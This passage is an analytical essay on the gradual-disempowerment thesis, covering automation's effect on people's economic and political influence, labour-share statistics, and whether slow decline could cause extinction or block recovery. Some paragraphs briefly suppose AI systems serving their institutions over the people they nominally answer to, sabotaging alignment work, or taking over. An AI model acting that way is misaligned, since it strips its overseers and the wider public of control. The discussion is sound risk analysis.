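In Critch's stories about automated companies, people lose the power to stop the machines some time before anyone starves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the longer version of their position paper, try to explain how that earlier loss could happen. They make six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
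2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because the systems need their labour and thinking.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
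6. If several of them drift away from people's interests together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

None of this requires AI systems to seek power or their abilities to jump suddenly. Most of the disagreement is about the second and third claims. If governments and companies would treat people just as well without needing them, automation threatens people's jobs but not necessarily their influence.

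### Explicit and implicit influence

Influence is explicit when people exert it on purpose, as when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. It is implicit when an institution has to take account of people because it depends on them. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey, and a government that wants revenue has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy, educated and at work. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence may matter more and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

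An invented country shows the difference. Its ten million adults earn $600 billion a year in wages, and its companies make $400 billion in profits. The government taxes both at 30%, so it collects $180 billion from wages and $120 billion from profits. Over twenty years, companies automate most of the work. Wages fall to $300 billion and profits rise to $2,700 billion. The government now collects $900 billion, only $90 billion of it from wages. It spends half of its revenue on a $45,000 grant for every adult. The average adult's income from wages and grants, after tax, rises from $42,000 to $66,000.

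Elections in this country are as free as before automation, but the government no longer has a financial reason to keep people with average incomes from leaving. Suppose a fifth of the adults, all such people, threaten to emigrate because they dislike a new law. Before automation, the government would have lost $36 billion a year in wage tax if they left, as well as some tax on the profits from their work. Now it would lose $18 billion a year in wage tax but save $90 billion in grants, leaving it $72 billion a year better off.

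### What changes in each system

Companies replace people with AI for several reasons. Rivals that automate can undercut companies that keep human staff. Training a person takes years, whereas copying a trained AI system costs little beyond the computing power to run it. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for their staff, but have few such obligations for software. When people expect machines to take over a profession, students avoid it and companies stop training people for it, which speeds up the change. As people earn a smaller share of the country's income, they also account for a smaller share of its spending, so companies have less reason to make what people want.

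Whether AI really reduces what people earn depends on how well it can work without them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a model that makes this precise. In one version, the total amount of thinking work *S* is

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω),

where *H* is human work, *AI* is the work of AI systems, β is the weight on human work, and ω measures how easily one can replace the other. If ω is negative, each needs the other, as a carpenter needs a saw. If ω is positive, AI can do the job alone. The table shows how the pay for thinking work would be divided if β were 0.5.

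| AI work per unit of human work | People's share if AI is a tool (ω = −0.5) | People's share if AI can replace them (ω = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 91% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1% |

The same growth in AI therefore makes people scarce and valuable in one case and nearly irrelevant in the other. But a small share of a large total can still be a good wage. In the last column, where AI does a hundred times as much work as people, total thinking work has risen about thirtyfold and each person earns five and a half times as much as at the start. Wages rise this much only if companies build computers and robots just as quickly. Growiec and colleagues expect these machines to be the bottleneck, in which case their owners would eventually receive nearly all the income.

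States depend on people to carry out their orders as well as to provide revenue. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh law leniently. Automating their jobs would remove that discretion, and AI surveillance could help a government break up a protest before it started. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret could become too complex for citizens to follow without help from other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical research that attributes the spread of schools and voting rights partly to governments' need for skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers.

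Their main comparison is with "rentier states", which live mostly on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are fairly comfortable. But these two countries fit the thesis better than poor ones would, because their citizens receive a lot from the state and have little say in how it governs.

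Culture has depended on people to spread ideas and customs, so an ideology that killed off its followers would eventually have nobody left to spread it. If AI systems also write, recommend and repeat ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading no matter how badly its followers fared. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same personality with little prompting.

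People can also rely on AI without losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, distinguishes deferring to an assistant from being disempowered by it. Someone who lets a chatbot plan their holiday has lost nothing important. The study focuses on people who are left with a distorted view of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. It treats even these cases as different from the permanent, society-wide loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

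### How losses spread

A government could tax companies that harm people, and the public could vote out a government that failed to. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, the state and culture can also transmit harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence lawmakers and public opinion.

In the invented country, companies provide 90% of the government's revenue, so ministers have far more to fear from the companies' threats to move abroad than from a strike. Some of the companies also own news services, which start describing people who live on grants as a burden. Voters become more willing to accept a cut in the grant, which leaves them with less money to oppose the next cut. The companies only want lower taxes, and nobody has planned to take power away from citizens.

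Protecting one system can also put more strain on another. Grants make up for lost wages, but the government, which used to depend on its citizens for money, now provides about two-thirds of the average adult's income.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks why the economy, the state and culture, which all work fairly well now, wouldn't help keep one another working. For example, people with grants could pay for their own campaigns. The best answer from Kulveit and colleagues is that the falling need for people weakens all three systems at the same time. That is a good reason not to count each system as a separate safeguard, but it doesn't show how quickly they would weaken or whether people would respond in time. On the second question, Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door and people still decide whether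 to go through it.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People suffer relative disempowerment if they stay well off but lose their share of influence. In the invented country, after-tax income from wages and grants rises by more than half per person, but falls from 42% to 22% of the country's total income. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that Indigenous cultures in North America today may be a parallel, because some are producing more elaborate art and reaching more people than ever while remaining marginal in the states around them.

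Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure necessities even though the economy is rich. Suppose food, housing and energy cost each adult in the invented country $20,000 a year, and the average adult has $66,000 a year to spend. If companies bid up the price of land and power until the same things cost $60,000, the average adult can still pay. If the government instead halves the grant and prices stay the same, the average adult has $43,500 and can pay easily. If both happen, the average adult cannot pay, because necessities cost $60,000 and they have only $43,500.

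If absolute disempowerment were worldwide and permanent, it would clearly be an existential catastrophe, because people would die out or live in lasting destitution. Relative disempowerment is harder to classify. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential, since people could no longer direct the economy's resources to ends they had chosen. But it would count as an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent and the future lost most of its value.

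*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Delegating decisions to pilots and pension managers does not meet this definition, because people can still change the rules. Likewise, the people of the invented country are not permanently disempowered as long as voters can still raise taxes on the companies or shut them down.

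Whether the future would lose most of its value depends on how the machines use their influence. Davidson argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might make better decisions on their behalf. If so, the future could be excellent even if people had little influence, unless self-government is a large part of what makes a future good. But if nearly all the world's resources went to calculations that nobody valued, most of what humanity could have achieved would be lost, even if everyone lived comfortably. Relative disempowerment of that kind would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

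### If people own the machines

In the invented country, people receive the $2,700 billion in profits. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among easily copied systems may push their pay down to little more than the cost of running them. If it doesn't, governments can tax that pay at more than 50% and give the money to people. He expects economic power to become concentrated among a few people, but doesn't expect humanity as a whole to lose it.

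Estimates of the loss depend heavily on whether they count ownership. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of all payments for labour, including AI labour. If companies in the invented country paid $300 billion in wages and $900 billion for AI services, human economic power would be 25%. It would still be 25% if every dollar spent on AI services went to human shareholders, so one cannot use this measure to answer Davidson.

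However, few people own enough assets to live on. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues report US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. They observe that it makes no difference to a country's residents whether profits go to foreigners or to AI systems that own themselves. A country with no AI companies could therefore lose nearly everything to automation even if humans somewhere owned every machine.

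In reply to the ownership argument, Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge (2024), who argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that people could lose their position as Europe's landowning aristocrats did. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they seemed likely to own the factories too. But the best returns came from new kinds of business that they did not understand, and many founders needed only a small loan to start. Investors can't avoid this problem by buying a little of everything, because the public can't buy shares in most new companies when they are growing fastest.

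Millidge adds that existing owners' share of the economy shrinks whenever newcomers capture some of the gains from growth. If that share shrank by 1% in every round of growth, it would halve in 69 rounds. He thinks that in practice existing owners capture less than half of new value. If their share halved in every round, it would fall to about 0.1% of its starting size after ten.

But the landowners lost out to other people. Humanity as a whole would lose out in the same way only if AI systems kept what they earned, and Millidge acknowledges that companies have little direct incentive to build systems that work for themselves. He thinks they could still appear by mistake, through malice, or as people grant AI increasing autonomy. He also thinks almost everyone might live in great abundance even as humanity's share shrank, so the loss would be relative.

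His argument about control is more convincing. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and they would know even less about one run by fast, very capable machines. People could therefore lose practical control while still owning almost everything. In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit gives the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since one was executed and another deposed. That history suggests that owners may fight for control, and that the process may be less peaceful than "gradual" implies.

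Spreading ownership more widely would not remove every problem either. *The AI Layoff Trap* models companies whose layoffs reduce one another's sales. In the model, even if the companies gave all their profits to workers, they would still automate more than was good for them as a group, unless workers spent every dollar of those profits on the industry's own products.

### Advisers and the people they serve

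Davidson expects aligned AI systems to warn people in time, mainly the few dozen leaders of large states and AI companies. Each of these leaders could have an excellent adviser and would badly want to avoid losing power.

In an earlier post about common responses to the thesis, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit asked whom such AI systems would serve. He argued that a very capable AI system is unlikely to be a faithful representative that someone runs at home. A large company or a government will probably have built it, and weaker AI systems will already have changed how that institution works. Commenting later on Davidson's post, Kulveit said that he and his co-authors expect an institution's AI to serve the institution's interests, not those of the people who nominally run it. In the invented country, the finance ministry's system might truthfully advise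 that cutting the grant would stop several large companies from leaving, which is good advice for a ministry that wants revenue.

Davidson asked in return why the people in office wouldn't see this coming and change the system's goals, or why a system loyal to the state would ignore the state's formal duty to protect its people. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that leaders might see it coming and accept it. A leader could agree to be rich and powerful for a century and let AI take over afterwards, and each leader who did so would pressure the others to do the same. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there is no obviously correct way to divide them.

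Davidson also doubts that AI systems would stay slightly misaligned for long. A society with millions of capable AI systems could set them to work on alignment. If the systems were reasonably well aligned, they would probably solve the remaining problems during the years a gradual decline would take. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would instead be a deliberate takeover. But he allows that the systems might neither solve the problems nor sabotage the work, because alignment might be very hard or people might not want truthful AI.

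Davidson is more convincing about a small elite, because Kulveit and his co-authors give reasons why powerful people might make a terrible bargain, but not why nearly all of them would. Their argument is stronger for everybody else. Even if an honest adviser told a citizen of the invented country exactly how much influence citizens had lost, the citizen would still need some way to make the government listen.

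### Redistribution

Voters could use their remaining power to make the state redistribute wealth. *What is Work For?* (2026) reviews standard theories of the politics of automation, which predict that people who lose work to machines will demand more government spending and support parties that promise it. Once wages are a small part of income, though, the taxes that fund this spending have to fall mainly on the owners of computers and robots, who receive most of the money.

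Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution, even if it kept people comfortable, would make their welfare depend even more on a government that needs them less. In the discussion of his post, Davidson asked why this dependence would be worse than today's, since wages also rely on the state to enforce contracts and protect property. One commenter answered that a worker who loses all their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses their pension may go hungry. If nobody could earn a living by working, everybody would be as vulnerable as the pensioner.

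Norway is a hopeful counterexample to the rentier states. It puts its oil revenue into a public fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens, and it has remained a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show that a government would share wealth with its citizens if it no longer needed their work at all.

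The timing of redistribution may therefore matter as much as its size. In the early years of automation, the invented country's workers still supply most of the revenue and can halt the economy. They could use that strength to win rights that would be hard to repeal later. If they wait until wages provide only a tenth of the revenue, they will have to rely on votes alone.

### Past automation

Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries, and in that time people have become far richer. *What is Work For?* cites evidence that earlier technology also reduced labour's share of national income, so a falling share is not in itself a sign of disaster.

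Autor and Kausik (2026) explain in *Resolving the automation paradox* how wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. The average hourly wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per hour. If the share falls from 60% to 57% and automation raises output from $100 to $110 an hour, the wage rises from $60 to $62.70. Using data from twelve industrialised countries, they estimate that a lower share would raise average wages in all of them. In the United States, each 1% fall in the share, such as from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

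These results have limits. If labor's share of income fell to zero, wages would be zero too, so at some point further falls must hurt workers. The theory locates that point only for a given amount of capital per worker. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. They expect wages to fall along with labor's share if the cause is companies gaining market power. Their American estimates rest on a statistical model that explains only 23% of the variation it is meant to explain, and their data end before the current generation of AI. They also warn that a falling share could put democratic government at risk if workers own little capital.

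Average consumption can also rise while some people become worse off. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) compares a simulated economy with and without automation. In one of its scenarios, total consumption is 18% higher with automation, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less. They depend on wages and receive almost none of the income from machines.

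Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI differs from earlier machines. Someone using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate and what the answer means, and AI can increasingly do both. When machines took over particular tasks, people moved to more complex ones, but if AI can do nearly all cognitive work, there may be no such tasks left. In a simplified scenario they adapt from earlier economic simulations, wages rise for years as automation proceeds, then collapse shortly before it is complete. If that is right, rising wages over the next few years would not refute their thesis, and wage figures could not confirm it until very late.

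### What the figures for 2026 show

Kulveit and colleagues use two American statistics to show that the economy still depends mostly on people. Labour receives about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), a share they describe as remarkably stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. More recent figures for labour's share look much lower, but they measure different things.

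| Measure | What it covers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that Kulveit and colleagues use | The whole economy, with an estimate for self-employed people's work | About 60% |
| Employee pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income | The whole economy, employees only | 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Official labour share | Businesses outside farming, with an estimate for self-employed people's work | 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 |

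The second figure comes from International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of the country's income. The third comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and is the lowest since that series began in 1947. The difference between either figure and 60% does not measure the effect of AI. The employee figure leaves out what self-employed people earn, so it would be lower than the baseline even if nothing had changed.

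The fairest comparison is between figures from the same series. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives the official labour share for early 2000 as 63.9%, so it has since fallen by about eleven points. This large fall casts doubt on the idea that the share is stable. But the share had already fallen by several points before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and economists have also blamed competition from abroad, the growth of dominant companies, weaker unions and an ageing population. Small quarterly changes mean little, because the Bureau revises its figures. It first put the share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.8%, below the 53.0% it later described as the record low.

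Workers' share of income can fall even while they earn more. If a country pays $50 billion to employees and $50 billion to everyone else, and these amounts grow by 4% and 12%, employees earn $2 billion more but their share drops from 50% to about 48%. International Business Times gives a similar explanation for the American figures, which is that corporate profits have grown considerably faster than pay.

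High consumer spending would not prove that ordinary people still direct the economy, especially if a few rich households did most of the spending. The consumer spending baseline is higher than the labour share because households also spend pensions, dividends, benefits and borrowed money, so spending can hold up for a long time after wages weaken. The baseline also includes medical care that government programmes pay for, which patients do not choose in the way they choose groceries.

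AI has probably caused little of the fall since 2000. Growiec and colleagues describe its economic effects as disappointing so far outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, probably because companies need time to adopt it and reorganise their work. Counting the businesses that use AI would not show how many people it has replaced, because a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements would count the same as a company that has replaced half its staff with AI.

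Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, including AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For the state, researchers could check whether governments that come to rely less on taxing wages also become less responsive to voters. In the invented country, labour's share of income fell from 60% to 10%, but nobody could tell from that figure alone whether citizens could still make the government raise their grant.

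## Could a slow decline kill everyone or prevent recovery?

The citizens of the invented country could lose all their influence and still have descendants living there in a thousand years. The argument's fifth step also includes two harsher outcomes, extinction and a collapse from which the survivors never rebuild. Both would be far worse than even the worst ordinary disasters. A famine that killed four billion people would be by far the deadliest event in history, yet it would leave about as many people alive as in the late 1970s.

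### Time, refuges and small groups

The main objection to the fifth step is that slow harms leave people time to adapt. Farmers can change crops, and coastal towns can move inland. People also live almost everywhere, from the Arctic to the Sahara, so a harm that ruins one region may spare another. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all these environments and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat or fail to respond to it. Florian Jehn, who reviews research on societal collapse, writes in *What could go wrong?* that most catastrophes leave some places where people could hold out. Even if a supervolcano cooled the Earth, places like Australia would stay fairly habitable.

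A small population that held out against the decline might be enough for humanity to survive. Estimates of the smallest population that could last for many generations range from about 150 people to 40,000, and groups of perhaps 70 may have first settled the Americas and Polynesia. Today's population of 8.3 billion would have to halve 23 times to fall below 1,000. At a steady loss of 1% a year, that would take almost 1,600 years.

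Each halving of the population would also halve the food it needs, so a shortage of farmland or water would tend to stop killing people long before everyone was dead. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes a "grace period" in which survivors could live on leftover supplies while they learned to manage without them. Humans have, after all, lived without modern technology for thousands of years and in very different climates.

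The objection is weaker against lasting harms. A hotter climate or a long-lived poison does not ease when the population falls, and the EA Forum essay treats extinction as more likely if the survivors also face climate change or radiation. Small, isolated groups are also fragile. If such a group had a 0.5% chance of dying out each year, it would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. With a hundred such groups, the chance that at least one lasted would be about 49%, and higher if they could resettle one another's land. This assumes that the groups die out independently, but a worldwide change in climate would threaten them all at once.

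### A chain of events ending by the year 3000

One answer to the objection is that several disasters could follow one another, each leaving people less able to withstand the next. *A Singular Chain of Events* (Tonn and MacGregor, 2009) describes a scenario of this kind in three stages. In the first, a series of events severely reduces the population within a few years. In the second, the survivors' civilisation and technology regress and more people die. In the third, global environmental events strike people who are no longer prepared for them. The last person dies of asphyxiation by the year 3000.

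Ordinary actions would play a different part in each block. Few things other than a war, an epidemic or a comparable disaster could kill a large share of humanity within years, so everyday decisions could hardly be the whole cause of the first block, though they could leave people less able to withstand it. Everyday decisions fit the second block best. A survivor who strips a turbine for its copper, or keeps a child home from school to bring in the harvest, is behaving sensibly, but enough of these decisions would leave nobody able to build a turbine. In the third block, the environmental events could be natural or a delayed effect of the fuel earlier generations burned and the land they cleared, and the survivors would fail to prepare because of the earlier regression.

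Tonn and MacGregor's scenario needs an unusual mechanism to end in extinction. Burning 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly all the fossil fuel that people could conceivably extract, would use up less than 3% of the oxygen in the air. Tonn and MacGregor found it difficult to reach extinction without a single decisive event.

Other extinction scenarios in the same journal issue have similar trouble with the last step. Carpenter and Bishop (2009), in *The seventh mass extinction*, begin with human causes. Warming leads to famine, flooding and resource wars, and genetically engineered organisms kill many more people. But their scenario ends with a cataclysmic impact around 2080. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the coming century, and neither warming nor terrorism makes that more likely. Jones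 (2009), in *Gaia bites back*, has the whole planet settle at a temperature too high for human life, and supposes that progress could flourish up to the "bitter end". That scenario needs no earlier collapse, but it needs far more warming than most climate scientists think possible.

### Which links are ordinary?

*Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) describes a more detailed chain of events, which Kemp calls speculative. It depends on stratospheric aerosol injection, which means cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If the spraying stops, decades of postponed warming arrive within years.

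| Link in Kemp's scenario | Main source |
|---|---|
| The world is 4°C warmer by 2075, partly because machine learning has used more energy than expected | Ordinary decisions, and a climate more sensitive than scientists had thought |
| A huge hurricane hits New York, and NATO starts spraying | A few governments trying to reduce the harm |
| Tension over the spraying, in societies awash with disinformation, leads to nuclear war | Deliberate killing |
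| Nuclear winter stops the spraying, and the Earth then warms by 4.5°C within decades | A physical effect of the war and of earlier emissions |
| A hastily evacuated laboratory releases a modified smallpox virus | An accident |
| The survivors cannot restart the spraying, because easily reached fuel has gone and many people reject industry | Ordinary decisions, before and after the war |
| Disease and hunger wear down the last person, a woman living near Dunedin in New Zealand | All of the above |

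In Kemp's scenario, ordinary decisions cause much of the warming and leave the survivors short of fuel, but these events would not lead to extinction without the war. Kemp says that a more equal and cooperative society with adaptable technology might have survived the same ecological conditions. That seems right, and it gives ordinary decisions a larger role than the table suggests, since they would do much to determine what kind of society faced the crisis. However, Kemp takes only a few sentences to go from a few billion survivors of the nuclear winter to extinction, which is the step that the adaptation objection is about.

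### How likely is a long chain?

Every extra link makes a chain less likely, but how much less depends on whether the links have a common cause. Suppose each link has a 20% chance of happening. If the links are independent, the chance of the whole chain is 0.2 raised to the power of the number of links.

Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that international cooperation breaks down. Each link has an 80% chance if cooperation breaks down and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Someone who studied any link by itself would still put its chance at 20%, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2.

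| Number of links | Chance of the whole chain if links are independent | Chance if they share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2% |

The shared cause makes the six-link chain about 800 times more likely. A reader who multiplies the separate probabilities in a story like Kemp's could therefore dismiss the story much too quickly. Kemp also gives a historical example of one condition making several failures more likely. The Maya city of Caracol came through one drought with few signs of breakdown. A similar drought later coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis, apparently because the city was by then torn by war and inequality.

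There could also be many chains. If a thousand independent six-link chains each had a 0.006% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 6%. But every chain that leads to extinction must include the deaths of the last survivors. If nothing earlier could raise the chance of that link above 1%, the chance of extinction could not exceed 1%, however many chains led to it. Writers who want to show that a slow decline could kill everyone would therefore do better to explain this link than to add more disasters before it.

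### What reviews of the research conclude

ÓhÉigeartaigh finds that most of the proposed causes could produce a global catastrophe but would be unlikely to kill everyone on their own. On climate change, he reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction very low, while other researchers say that scientists have hardly studied the worst cases. In one model, clouds that cool the Earth could break up if carbon dioxide reached 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, which would add another 8°C of warming. The researchers who built the model say that large uncertainties remain.

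ÓhÉigeartaigh expects substantial harm from losing the services that ecosystems provide, but he knows of no direct path from that loss to extinction. Pollution, eroded soil and exhausted resources could leave civilisation considerably less resilient. He cites a literature survey by Kareiva and Carranza, who argue that civilisation would survive ecological damage except in unlikely circumstances, such as the loss of 90% of biodiversity. Chemicals that disrupt hormones may also reduce fertility, and are one possible cause of a worldwide fall in births. He thinks it is premature to call them an extinction threat but wants more research.

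Combined causes worry him more. Several past mass extinctions probably involved stresses that made each other worse. For example, the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago hit a world that volcanic eruptions in India had already damaged. A civilisation recovering from nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. But he writes that "total human extinction remains a very high bar" even for several of these threats together.

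Kemp is less reassured, and says we do not know whether ecological breakdown could end in extinction. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000, but Kemp criticises him for answering the easier question of whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. People could die out on a planet that could still support them, as they do in Kemp's own scenario. This criticism is fair, but the answer to the easier question is still useful, because people could hold out in any regions that stayed habitable.

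Kemp is more persuaded by the writer Mark Lynas, who argues from the geological record that warming of 5°C to 6°C or more could lead to human extinction. Kemp also cites a 2021 analysis which found that 5.2°C of warming would probably cause a mass extinction. The chance of warming on that scale is small but not negligible. On his reading of recent research, a doubling of greenhouse gases has an 18% chance of warming the Earth by at least 4.5°C. The evidence that a mass extinction would end humanity is weaker. More than three-quarters of species disappear in a mass extinction, but some survive, and humans can store grain, heat shelters and carry seeds to other continents, which no earlier species could do. Those abilities depend partly on civilisation, however, so past mass extinctions are a better guide to humanity's prospects if society has already collapsed.

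The two reviewers agree that no single environmental hazard is likely to kill everyone directly, and that combinations deserve more attention. The evidence is thinnest for combinations. Kemp says that researchers have no proven method for telling when a crisis could spiral into global calamity, and ÓhÉigeartaigh says that the complexity of interacting risks makes it hard to assign them probabilities. Their judgments about whether combined causes could kill everyone are therefore informed guesses.

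### Climate tipping points in 2026

The evidence of severe harm is much stronger. Global Tipping Points (2025), a report by 160 authors, concludes that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point at 1.4°C of warming. Parts of the polar ice sheets may have crossed theirs too, which would eventually raise sea levels by several metres. According to the report, two other changes could happen below 2°C of warming. Climate change and deforestation together could cause widespread dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, is at risk of collapse.

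*Puntos de inflexión climáticos* (EcoAvant, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Geoscience* which found that the Greenland ice sheet, the Atlantic circulation, the Amazon and the South American monsoon have all lost stability in recent decades, but that none has yet passed a point of no return. *Collapse of a Key Ocean Current System Could Be Locked In* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that November 2026 was the first month on record in which the world was more than 2°C warmer than before industrialisation. Most models had projected that this would not happen until the mid-2030s. One month above 2°C is not the same as long-term warming of 2°C, but it is a reason to be less confident that the thresholds are far away.

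These findings fall far short of showing that humanity would go extinct. Losing coral reefs would damage the livelihoods of hundreds of millions of people, rising seas would affect hundreds of millions, and more than a hundred million depend on the Amazon. Most of those people would be poorer or have to move, and billions of others live elsewhere. Seas would also rise slowly enough for people to move away, although they might find borders closed.

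Global Tipping Points warns that a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would radically undermine food and water security worldwide and bring severe winters to north-western Europe. Experts who took part in a war game about such a collapse expected "severe social and economic consequences", as Common Dreams reported in *Experts Who War-Gamed Ocean Current System Collapse* (2026). Mike Barrett of WWF-UK, an author of the tipping points report, said in comments published by the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025) that if we lost the Amazon, the ice sheets and vital ocean currents, we would face "a truly catastrophic outcome for all humanity".

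A catastrophe for all humanity can leave most people alive, and none of these warnings includes an account of how failed harvests would kill the last survivors. The word "irreversible" can also mislead. An ice sheet may not grow back when the air cools again, as in the tipping model, but people may still recover from its loss. Tipping points are much better evidence for the argument's second and fourth steps, in which small harms wear down shared conditions and pass a point of no return, than for its fifth.

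### Collapse without recovery

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes a permanent loss of civilisation's essential capacities from a loss that lasts for generations or centuries but can still be reversed. By this definition, survivors could recover without rebuilding today's institutions or machines, as long as they regained what a viable civilisation needs.

In *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024), Jehn tried to estimate how long a complete recovery would take by looking at how long each stage took the first time.

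| Stage | Estimated time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | 2,000 years | Archaeology of the Near East, and the length of ancient population declines |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | The growth of complexity in 23 regional histories |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years | The falling share of workers on farms since about 1500 |

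The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Survivors who kept farming would skip the first stage, and those who kept towns and written law might skip most of the second.

Jehn calls this an educated guess, and the history behind it is a weak guide. The estimates assume favourable conditions and come from places where the change happened. Modern humans have existed for perhaps 200,000 years and spent nearly all of that time without farms, so Jehn thinks the first stage was unlikely to happen at all. Industry arguably arose only once, in Britain, and then spread. The population declines are a doubtful substitute for the first stage, because the people who recovered from them did not have to invent agriculture. Past societies could also learn from more developed neighbours, which nobody would have after a global collapse. China, for example, cut the share of its workers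 on farms from about 80% to 25% in fifty years by using methods that other countries had already developed.

Survivors would have books, though, and better crops than the first farmers did. Thousands of years of breeding have made modern grains far more productive than their wild ancestors. Survivors could learn from books how to purify water or rotate crops. Books are less help with skills learned by practice, such as making good steel, and these could disappear once the last people who had them died. A recovery that took longer than a lifetime would therefore be harder than one that began at once.

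It is unclear how much depleted resources would hinder a recovery. The cheapest coal and oil are gone, and if Britain needed cheap coal to industrialise, a second industrial revolution might be much harder. But metals would still be available in cities and landfills, already mined and refined, and there would still be rivers and wind. A society that had to run on charcoal and waterwheels might build railways late or never, but the lack of coal would not stop it from having vaccines, courts or astronomy.

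A damaged climate may be the most serious obstacle to recovery. *Our Hunter Gatherer future* (2019) presents evidence that farming became possible only because the climate of the Holocene, roughly the past 10,000 years, has been unusually stable. If warming ended that stability, survivors who knew how to grow wheat might still lose the crop every few years. They would emit very little, so the planet would gradually cool, but that could take thousands of years, and the new climate might be less stable than the Holocene's.

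Survivors of a collapse could take a very long time to rebuild and still be likely to succeed. Their odds depend on how their chance of rebuilding compares with their chance of dying out first. If in any century they had a 1% chance of rebuilding and a 0.1% chance of dying out, they would probably take thousands of years, but they would have about a 91% chance of eventually succeeding. If the two chances were equal, their chance of success would be 50%, and if dying out were ten times as likely as rebuilding, it would be only about 9%. Even a dark age of 5,000 years is short compared with the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have existed. It might therefore destroy little of the future's value, and so might not count as an existential catastrophe under an expected-value definition like the one Greaves proposes. However, a recovered civilisation could collapse again.

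Models can illustrate repeated collapse but cannot establish how likely recovery is. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulated several imagined civilisations 200 times each over 1,000 years. Two never collapsed. Another, called "Big Brother", collapsed nearly ten times on average, so it usually recovered within about a century. By Jehn's figures, a full recovery from hunting and gathering would take more than 1,000 years. The results differ mostly because the simulated collapses are much milder and because the researchers built the ability to recover into the model.

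### Survivors with competitors

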